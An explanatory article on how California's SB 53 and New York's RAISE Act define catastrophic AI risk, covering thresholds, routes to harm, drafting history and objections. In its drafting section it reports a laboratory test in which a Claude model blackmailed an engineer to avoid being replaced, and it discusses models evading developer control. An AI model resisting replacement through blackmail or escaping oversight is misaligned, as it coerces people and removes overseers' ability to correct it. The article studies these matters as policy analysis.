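# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic AI risk

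## What the two laws require and where the definition of catastrophe fits

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws that regulate the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under both, the largest of these companies must assess their own models for catastrophic risk, publish how they guard against it, and report certain incidents to the state. Both laws define "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and in one of a few listed ways. Most of the laws' requirements depend on this definition, which doesn't refer to a model's intelligence.

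California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York took longer to enact its law. Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul received it only in December, and she signed it that month after insisting on changes, as Berman and Oberfield (2025) recount in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. In her approval message, she complained that the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". New York customarily settles such disagreements through a chapter amendment, a second bill that the legislature passes after the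 governor signs the first, to make the agreed changes. Hochul's first offer nearly copied SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025), and the final deal kept the California law as its base, with a few additions to strengthen it.

The bill that carried out the deal, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the entire article written by the first bill. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and the new article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So anything written about the RAISE Act before the December deal describes a largely different law. The state is preparing to enforce the new one. In November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit, and the Department of Financial Services, which will run the law day to day, opened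 registration for large developers, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Who the laws cover

Both laws start from the idea of a foundation model, an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This includes the model behind a chatbot that writes code, translates letters and answers medical questions, but not a program that only plays chess.

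A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer, such as fine-tuning (further training to adjust the model's behaviour) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a rich parent company therefore counts as a large developer.

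Businesses that only use, host or build products on someone else's model fall outside both the frontier and the large category, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. For example, a hospital that uses a purchased chatbot to handle appointments doesn't have to report to either state under these laws. New York further limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

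Neither statute uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). It usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and much of the public argument about AI danger concerns it. Whether a company has duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends on its revenue and the amount of computation used to train its models, and those duties address the harm a model might do. A covered company that announced it had built AGI would take on no new duties for that reason alone, but it would still have to consider whether the model could cause a catastrophe as the statutes define it.

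### The definition as five questions

The statutes pack the definition of catastrophic risk into one very long sentence, with a short list of exceptions after it. It is easier to handle as five questions:

1. **Is the harm large enough?** The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. This is the size test.
2. **Does the harm come from one incident?** The casualties or losses must arise "from a single incident". This is the single-incident rule.
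3. **Does the model contribute materially and foreseeably?** The risk itself must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. **Does the harm come by a listed route?** There are three. The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
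5. **Is the harm excluded?** The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute.

A risk is catastrophic only if the first four answers are yes and the last is no.

Whether a foreseeable risk of 60 deaths is catastrophic under the definition depends on how the deaths would occur. Suppose a developer can foresee that its model, running unsupervised, might break into a hospital network and disable equipment, killing 60 patients. That is a catastrophic risk, but changing one fact could take it outside the definition. If the likely toll is 40 deaths and $300 million in damage, the harm falls below both thresholds. If the 60 deaths come from six unrelated break-ins over a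 year, no single incident is large enough. If the model only made minor improvements to attack software that would have worked anyway, its contribution is hard to call material. If a human criminal supervises the model throughout, the risk no longer qualifies under the cyberattack category, which covers only conduct without meaningful oversight. If the break-in is part of a lawful federal operation, the exclusion applies.

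The defined term is also a *risk*, so the definition can apply before anyone has died. A developer must apply it in advance to events that may never happen, relying mostly on its own tests. The result depends heavily on the meaning of words such as "foreseeable" and "material", which neither statute defines.

### Whether New York's wording differs

New York's definition is the same as California's in substance. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), has "fifty" where California has "50", drops California's repetition of the billion dollars in figures, and punctuates the list differently. The numbers, the three routes and the three exclusions are the same. The supporting rules on property also match. Both laws count intangible as well as tangible property, and neither counts a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, as a loss.

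The text around the definition differs more between the two laws, and a court or regulator could eventually use it to read the same words differently. California's legislative findings list specific dangers, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and attribute them to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The matching passage in the official New York print, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), stops at the words "catastrophic risks" and gives no examples. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, an instruction New York's bill lacks.

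New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the law, whereas California gave its agency no comparable general power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. New York is therefore more likely than California to spell out by regulation what a phrase like "meaningful human oversight" requires.

The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature can amend that definition at any time, but no official is responsible for regularly checking whether it still fits. New York's annual report, due from 2028, may recommend changes to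 any part of that state's law.

### Which duties depend on the answer

Almost every substantive duty in the two laws involves the definition of catastrophe. The table outlines those duties. In it, "large" means a large frontier developer and "all" means every frontier developer.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where catastrophic risk comes in | Difference between the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large | It is the framework's subject | New York wants the description "in detail" |
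| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All, with more from large | Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments | None of substance |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large | Only assessments of catastrophic risk count | New York's office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Some of the reportable events refer back to it | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
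| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All, with more from large | The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management | None of substance |
| Protect whistleblowers | All | An employee may report a danger resulting from it | California only |

Both laws centre on the frontier AI framework, a public document in which a large developer explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). The developer chooses its own thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

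A smaller frontier developer's transparency report on a new model need only contain basic information, such as a contact mechanism, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may put all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

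The summaries of internal use cover models running inside the company, perhaps before any release. A large developer sends them to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) or to the New York office every three months, unless it has arranged another schedule. Its framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The summaries are exempt from both states' public records laws, and so are reports of critical safety incidents, which the laws define separately. The public will get only anonymised, aggregated accounts of the incidents, in annual reports that begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

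Of the two laws, only California's protects whistleblowers, and it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate when one of these employees tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. This chapter of SB 53 repeats the whole definition of catastrophic risk but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", as the AGORA text shows. The protection therefore extends to reports about a frontier developer's models that are too small to count as frontier models. New York's bill originally included whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them in an earlier round of amendments, according to MultiState's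 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Disclosure without a ban

Neither law prohibits a company from building or releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer could find that its new model poses such a risk, publish a summary of that finding and release the model the same day without violating these provisions. It needs no licence or safety approval from the state. New York's bill originally required a third-party audit, but MultiState notes that neither final law does. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

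The case for this design is that legislators do not yet know enough to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and putting public bodies in a position to check it. This is reasonable if disclosure does produce the evidence, but it also means that companies can omit a danger from the mandatory risk disclosures if it falls outside the definition, however serious it is.

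The laws come closer to a prohibition in two places. First, a developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own published framework, so a company that has promised to hold back a model above some threshold breaks the law if it releases the model anyway. It can change the promise, though, if it publishes the change and a justification. Second, New York's registration rule bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. That statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't address how dangerous the model is.

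In both states, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer, but not a smaller one, for breaching the main duties. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

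## How the definition was drafted and why it names harms instead of AGI

The definition of catastrophic risk took about two years and several rewrites to reach its present form. It comes from California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. New York's legislators meanwhile passed their own definition, then replaced it with California's.

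The table compares five versions. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act defined a "critical harm", while the other three texts define "catastrophic risk".

| Text | Casualties | Dollars | Listed routes | One incident or a course of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, but not for CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | A series of cyberattacks counts; otherwise silent |
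| SB 53 as amended 8 July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; evading control | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; evading control | A single incident |
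| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Silent |
| RAISE Act after its chapter amendment | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 as enacted | A single incident |

### SB 1047 and critical harm

The earliest drafts of SB 1047 focused on what a model could do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*, gives the original term as "hazardous capability", meaning the capability to enable certain listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that its model had such a capability.

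In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 1047 to refer throughout to the harms a model could cause or enable. According to the committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill had been switching between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", and the definition of one pointed to the other.

They also removed the "significantly more difficult" condition because the committee reasoned that it might keep the bill from covering a hypothetical stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since the robot's maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors explained that they had only wanted to exempt information that people could find elsewhere, so the committee narrowed the exemption to publicly accessible information. It called this fix imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another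 advanced AI. SB 53 closes that gap by requiring a public source other than a foundation model.

The version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), ended its list of critical harms with a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A court could have applied it to a danger that nobody had foreseen in 2024. SB 53 has no catch-all, but it includes a model evading the control of its developer or user as a route to catastrophic harm, which SB 1047's list did not. Elsewhere, SB 1047 treated the escape of model weights, or a model acting other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

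The definition mattered more in SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the same finding leads to a disclosure.

### What changed between July and September 2025

The drop in the casualty figure from 100 to 50 is the hardest change to explain. It dates from mid-July, when the same Assembly committee took up SB 53 and Wiener agreed to a set of amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the 16 July hearing, discusses the other main amendments at length but gives no reason for this one, and it describes the existing threshold as capturing only "the most dire situations". The lower figure also makes the definition wider, whereas nearly every later change to the bill made it narrower.

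Most of the other July amendments also strengthened the bill, adding independent audits from 2030 and a duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about imminent threats to life. By early September, Wiener had given up the audits and much else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists the changes and says they were made "to address opposition concerns". It doesn't say who asked for which changes, but a letter in the July analysis gives a good indication.

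In the letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident" overlapped and that using all three was confusing. They called it contradictory to count both harm from a single incident and harm from a scheme or course of conduct. They also suggested leaving out blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, non-material contributions and cyber threats.

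They got much of what they asked for. The September text merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" and counted only harm from a single incident, so losses from many separate events are no longer added together. It adopted three of the six suggested exclusions, covering federal activity, public information and non-material contributions. It kept extortion, theft by false pretence and cyberattacks, and added the exception for equity losses.

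Merging the two terms changed the meaning of the definition. In July, a dangerous capability was something a model had the capacity to do, but under the final text, the incident must involve a model actually doing one of the listed things. The final law also omits a requirement in the July amendments that a developer tell the state the first time a model crossed the developer's own threshold for a dangerous capability, whether or not the model had hurt anyone.

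The definition also came to cover fewer of the ways a model could contribute to harm. In July, it covered a model that merely assisted a human hacker. By September, the model had to carry out the cyberattack itself, with no meaningful human oversight. For other crimes, the standard changed from "limited human intervention" to no meaningful human oversight, and a short list of named crimes replaced the open-ended category of serious or violent felonies.

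The statute's merged definition requires both a large enough harm and a listed route, but it is easy to misread. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, presents the size test and the routes as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, any evasion of control would be a catastrophic risk, even if it could never hurt anybody.

Wiener also made concessions on incident reporting. The July version required reports of any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The September version required them only if the access led to death or bodily injury, so the state may not learn of a theft until someone is hurt. It also no longer required reports of loss of control that damaged only property. Outside the definitions, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million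 to $500 million.

The trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. But in the parts of their September letter that the committee printed, they no longer directly criticized the definition of catastrophic risk. Their objections included the bill's focus on large companies, its penalties and its whistleblower rules, whose key terms they called subjective. Anthropic, which would have to comply with the law, wrote in support of the bill.

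New York adopted SB 53's definition when Hochul and the legislature agreed to use the California law as their base. New York's June 2025 bill did not cover evading control separately, and it set what the Future of Privacy Forum called a narrower standard of liability, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Adopting California's definition roughly halved the casualty figure and added loss of control, but it also brought in the single-incident rule.

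### The reasons the drafters gave

In his veto message, Newsom objected to how SB 1047 selected models, by size and cost, but not to its list of harms. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

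Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

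This advice is the closest thing on record to an official reason for the definition. Both 2025 analyses quote it and then introduce the definition with the words "To that end". The committee argued that each item on the list had previously required expert-level knowledge. It wrote that a search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. It added that a large cyberattack used to require a skilled computer scientist, but a model can now write the malicious code and find the weak points itself.

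The argument works well for weapons and cyberattacks but badly for murder, assault and theft, which have never required an expert. The new concern with these crimes is that software might commit them unsupervised. The committee does mention models that operate "with minimal or no human prompting", but that reason is about autonomy and has little to do with expertise. The argument is also a little awkward because the same committee had removed a marginal-risk test from SB 1047 a year earlier, because of the example of the robot with the knife. The drafters used marginal risk to help choose SB 53's list of harms, but a developer does not have to show that its model makes each harm easier than a search engine would, although the exclusion for public information partly serves that purpose.

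The working group also influenced the choice of dangers. The July analysis reprints a letter from Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, quoting the group's finding that some risks had "unclear but growing evidence". The group's examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control reappear in the bill's findings and closely match the routes to harm in the statute. The statute's list of crimes comes from SB 1047.

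The evidence itself was mixed. Some of the best came from the companies. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong enough at cyber tasks to trip an early warning, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee added experiments of its own choosing:

- In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots needed less than an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get protocols for making them. This showed that the information was within reach, but nobody tested whether a novice could follow it in a laboratory.
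- In 2022, researchers took an AI system for designing drugs and rewarded it for toxicity. It generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. That was a specialised system, however, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models.
- For loss of control, the committee cited laboratory tests, such as one in which a Claude model, having learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, turned to blackmail. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the danger and that the body of evidence was small, though growing.

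This was enough to justify asking companies what they knew, and the bill's findings offer roughly that justification. According to the findings, companies that study the effects of their own technology in private end up knowing far more than the public does, and developers had already promised to write safety protocols and release the results of risk assessments. By naming harms that the companies were already testing for, the bill could turn those promises into duties without requiring new methods of measurement.

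The working group's report cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Wiener added a revenue threshold anyway, to spare startups, and later raised it.

### Why the law doesn't use AGI

The drafters knew about AGI. The September analysis says the race to create it is on and quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that it could be "a few thousand days" away. It also raises the possibility that an AGI could build its own successor. A year earlier, the committee had more bluntly presented SB 1047 as a framework for oversight in the face of possible human extinction. But neither the veto message nor the findings nor the committee's analyses explain why the definition leaves AGI out, so any explanation is an inference. There are three reasonable ones.

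SB 53 names harms instead of AGI probably mainly because Wiener built it on SB 1047, which already used a list of harms in its early drafts. AGI had never been the test, so nobody had to decide to remove it in 2025.

Another possible explanation is that the drafters wanted to avoid an argument over what AGI is. The September analysis calls AGI and the self-improvement that might follow it "vaguely-defined milestones" and notes that some experts doubt they are even attainable. If a law applied only to AGI, someone would have to decide when a model qualified, and a company that wanted to avoid the law would have every reason to deny that its model did. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had already called the evasion of human control "highly abstract" and demanded clear technical criteria, and opponents would have found AGI much easier to criticize. This explanation is plausible,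 but no drafter is on record giving it.

The third inference is that naming harms makes sense if the aim is to prevent mass casualties. AGI describes how capable a system is, but a capable system need not hurt anyone, and a model far short of AGI could still help someone make a nerve agent. The weakness is that a list of harms covers only those someone thought to include, while a test based on capability could apply before anyone knew what form the harm would take. The July plan to report newly crossed capability thresholds was a compromise between the two. It needed no definition of AGI and would have warned the state before any harm occurred. Wiener dropped the plan that summer, and for anyone worried about AGI, this may be the most significant of his concessions.

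### Objections to regulating catastrophic harms

The most common objection in 2025 was that the catastrophes were speculative. Chamber of Progress wrote that the definition covered hypothetical scenarios that might not reflect what AI could do. It argued that companies might be investigated over assumptions about what a model could enable, even if the model had done nothing of the kind, and that startups would spend money on paperwork about unrealistic misuse. Part of its letter seems to address an older draft, because it criticises the phrase "materially likely" and a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, neither of which appears in the July text. The underlying worry was still fair, given how much of the evidence came from laboratory tests.

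The committee replied by citing what the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless, but if a government waits for proof, a sudden jump in capability could leave it unprepared. The working group added that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and that energy companies had run simulations predicting harms from their products long before those harms became part of the public debate.

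Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the law requires. If the risk turns out to be imaginary, SB 53 will have made some large companies pay for writing reports, most of which they were writing anyway. SB 1047 could have kept a useful model off the market because of the same imaginary risk, so the objection was stronger against that bill. The objection has also weakened since these letters were written in the summer of 2025, because models have become much better at hacking.

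The Chamber of Commerce coalition accepted that the harms were real but argued that they were not unique to AI. It wrote that criminals already use computers and the internet to attack critical infrastructure with ransomware, and that such attacks can kill people and cost a fortune. A definition that included the misuse of AI models "of all sizes" in these familiar ways would therefore miss what was new about advanced AI. The drafters largely accepted this argument when they removed mere assistance with cyberattacks and restricted the bill to frontier models. As a result, the cyberattack route does not cover attacks that a human criminal supervises.

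The opposite objection is that the law focuses on disasters and ignores the harm AI already does, such as discrimination in hiring, misinformation and invasions of privacy. Newsom's veto message made a similar point, criticising SB 1047 for overlooking critical decisions and sensitive data. Chamber of Progress also contrasted hypothetical risks with "actual, demonstrable harms". The committee's analysis gives the objection some support, because it says that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and the displacement of workers have already had real effects, while it lists loss of control among the "less-established" risks. By that account, California regulated some of the dangers with the weakest evidence, even though its governor had asked for a law based on evidence.

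There are two good replies. First, evidence isn't the only thing that matters. A biased hiring tool does serious damage, but people can detect it, sue over it and fix it, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen. Second, SB 53 was never meant to be California's only AI law. Much everyday harm depends on how an employer, landlord or hospital uses a system, so rules for the organisations using AI may fit it better than rules for a few model developers. Legislators were considering separate bills on automated decisions in the same session, including AB 1018 and SB 420, though such bills protect people only if they pass. Groups that campaign on everyday harms also apparently saw no conflict. TechEquity Action, whose sister organisation's AI principles focus on jobs, housing and healthcare, supported SB 53, as did Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

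## The size test: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in one incident

Most everyday harm from AI could never count as catastrophic under SB 53 or the RAISE Act because each incident is too small. The size test requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident. The test's wording, especially "property" and "single incident", probably excludes more harm than the two numbers do.

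### Counting the people

The laws require at least 51 casualties, but people often misstate the test. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the threshold as "50 or more". So does Johnson's CalMatters article, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, which also omits the word "serious" before "injury". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, introducing the bill in September 2025, wrote "more than 50 deaths" and left out injuries.

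Counting injuries as well as deaths makes a large difference. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 13 people, far below the threshold. But hospitals classed 54 of their patients as critical or severe, which would be enough to meet the threshold without counting the deaths.

Deaths and serious injuries count toward one total, so an incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 41 would meet the casualty threshold. Property damage is counted separately. An attack that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither threshold, because each must be exceeded. The victims can be anywhere in the world, because the definition has no geographical limit.

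Neither statute defines "serious injury". Elsewhere, the text of SB 53 in AGORA uses "bodily injury" (in its list of reportable incidents) and "serious physical injury" (in its rule on emergencies). A lawyer could argue that "serious injury" must therefore be broader and include, for example, severe psychological harm, though careless drafting is at least as likely to explain the different wording.

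Other California statutes define serious injury differently, so they don't settle the matter. The Penal Code counts a concussion or a broken bone as a serious bodily injury. The Labor Code's definition for workplace accidents generally requires a hospital stay, an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement. If a model crashed a train and broke 60 people's arms, the crash could meet the size test under the Penal Code's definition but not the Labor Code's.

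### What counts as property

The $1 billion threshold covers "damage to, or loss of, property", so theft counts even if the stolen property is undamaged. The law firm Goodwin (2025) shortens this phrase to "property damage", which is too narrow. Property can also be intangible, which presumably includes cryptocurrency, data and software.

Model weights are intangible property and might be worth billions, so on a literal reading, a model that copied itself to outside servers could cause a catastrophic loss to its own developer. But the developer would still have its copy, so it's unclear how much it would have lost.

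The biggest uncertainty is whether lost income counts toward the $1 billion, such as when a factory or hospital is intact but can't operate. Insurers call this business interruption, and lawyers ordinarily treat it as economic loss rather than property damage. The California Supreme Court relied on that distinction in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when it refused to let local businesses recover income lost during a long gas leak that hadn't damaged their property. But that was a negligence case, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally, so a judge could decide differently under SB 53.

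The committee's September analysis makes this harder to resolve because one passage uses the enacted wording while another still uses the July draft's phrase, "damage to rights in money or property". The July phrase arguably covers more, such as a hospital's right to collect payment for treatment it has already given.

Lost equity value is more clearly excluded. If a company's market value falls by $50 billion after its AI agent attacks a customer, none of that loss counts. The exclusion covers only equity, which cryptocurrency usually is not. A large theft of a cryptocurrency can lower its price, causing paper losses for holders whose coins were not stolen, but a lower price is hard to describe as damage to the coin.

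The exclusion of equity slightly supports a broad reading of "property", because legislators would have had no reason to exclude equity if a fall in value could never be a loss of property. But the committee wrote that the amendment merely "clarifies" the point, and legislators often exclude things just to be safe.

Neither statute explains how to value property or whether to subtract stolen money that the victim later recovers. Neither adjusts the $1 billion threshold for inflation, so it will slowly become easier to reach. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion would lose about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

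### What counts as one incident

The harm must arise from a single incident, but the deaths can be spread over time. If a model helps someone release a pathogen once and the disease kills thousands of people over two years, those deaths all arise from one incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes the opposite case, in which one model threatens hundreds of lives "through separate channels and at different times". Those deaths might never count as a catastrophic risk.

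The single-incident requirement matters more for AI than for most other dangers, because one operator can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A human fraudster has limited time and tends to pick a few rich targets. A large group of AI agents could steal $2,000 each from a million people, $2 billion in total, without any single theft being large enough to attract attention.

Neither statute defines "incident", so it is open to argument whether those million thefts count as one. The insurance dispute over the World Trade Center shows how expensive this ambiguity can be. The leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, had about $3.5 billion of cover per "occurrence", and the dispute was over whether two planes hitting two towers counted as one occurrence or two. Some insurers had used a form that defined an occurrence to include a series of similar causes, so they owed for one. A jury found that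 nine others, whose policies had no such definition, owed for two.

### Four worked examples

The harm must also come by a listed route, and the model must contribute enough to it, but this section considers only size. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 but also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct".

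| Harm | Enacted text | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| An agent steals $1.2 billion from one exchange | Passes | Passes |
| Sixty separate frauds take $20 million each | Fails, unless a court treats them as one incident | Passes if they form one scheme or course of conduct |
| A software failure costs hospitals $3 billion in revenue but damages no assets | Probably fails | Probably fails, though the hospitals have a better argument |
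| An attack kills exactly 50 people and injures no one | Fails by one person | Fails by 51 people |

The exchange theft is the easy case because the coins are intangible property, the exchange has lost them, and the $1.2 billion loss exceeds $1 billion. An agent might move the money in hundreds of transfers over a weekend, but few people would count each transfer as a separate incident. Whether the theft meets the threshold could become doubtful if investigators froze $300 million of the coins on Monday, reducing the net loss to $900 million.

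The sixty frauds also add up to $1.2 billion, but whether they count as one incident depends on how they were carried out. If one agent exploited a flaw in shared payment software and robbed sixty banks overnight, a court could reasonably find a single incident. If it invented a different story for each victim over a year, the enacted text would almost certainly exclude the losses, while the July draft would probably have included them as a course of conduct. If sixty unrelated criminals each used their own copy of the model, even the July draft might not have covered the losses.

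The hospitals' $3 billion is the largest financial loss in the table, but probably none of it counts toward the $1 billion threshold under the enacted text. Most of it probably wouldn't have counted under the July draft either. The hospitals could have argued that the failure damaged their "rights in money", but a hospital has no right to payment for an operation it hasn't performed. The failure could still meet the size test if cancelled operations and delayed ambulances killed or seriously harmed more than 50 patients.

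In the last example, one more death or serious injury would make the attack large enough to meet the size test. The minimum was 101 casualties in the July draft and 100 in New York's first version.

### How real cyber losses compare

NotPetya is the standard example of an enormous cyberattack. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the malware through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world, wiping computers. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, over ten times the $1 billion threshold, but much of that was lost business.

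The drug company Merck reported about $410 million in lost sales over two years, plus about $285 million in manufacturing and clean-up costs in 2017, after some insurance payments. The lost sales are business interruption, and only part of the other costs would be property damage. If Merck was typical, NotPetya might still have met the $1 billion threshold, since property damage would only need to make up a little over a tenth of the $10 billion total. But it would qualify only if the release of the malware counted as the single incident. If each company's infection counted separately, probably none would qualify.

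The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, one of the costliest software failures in history, was caused by a faulty update from the security company, not an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and delaying medical care. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, with $1.94 billion of that in health care. Most of the losses came from interrupted business. The update didn't wipe the machines, and technicians could repair them by deleting a file. The outage would therefore probably fail the dollar test, for the same reason as the imaginary hospitals.

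By contrast, the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korea, meets the $1 billion threshold on its own, though it hurt far fewer businesses than the CrowdStrike outage. The dollar threshold covers theft and destruction much better than disruption, even though a cyberattack on a hospital, port or payment system may do most of its economic damage by stopping work.

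### Thresholds in other laws

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares large terrorism losses with insurers, has much lower thresholds. The Treasury Secretary can certify an attack as terrorism only if insured property and casualty losses exceed $5 million. Federal payments begin only when insured losses from certified attacks in a calendar year exceed $200 million, a fifth of California's $1 billion. The programme also adds together losses from separate attacks and can count business interruption if the policies cover it, while SB 53 does neither.

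A federal law that lets the US Attorney General help local police investigate mass killings defines them as three or more killings "in a single incident", and it doesn't define that phrase either. A threshold of three makes sense there because meeting it only allows the FBI to help.

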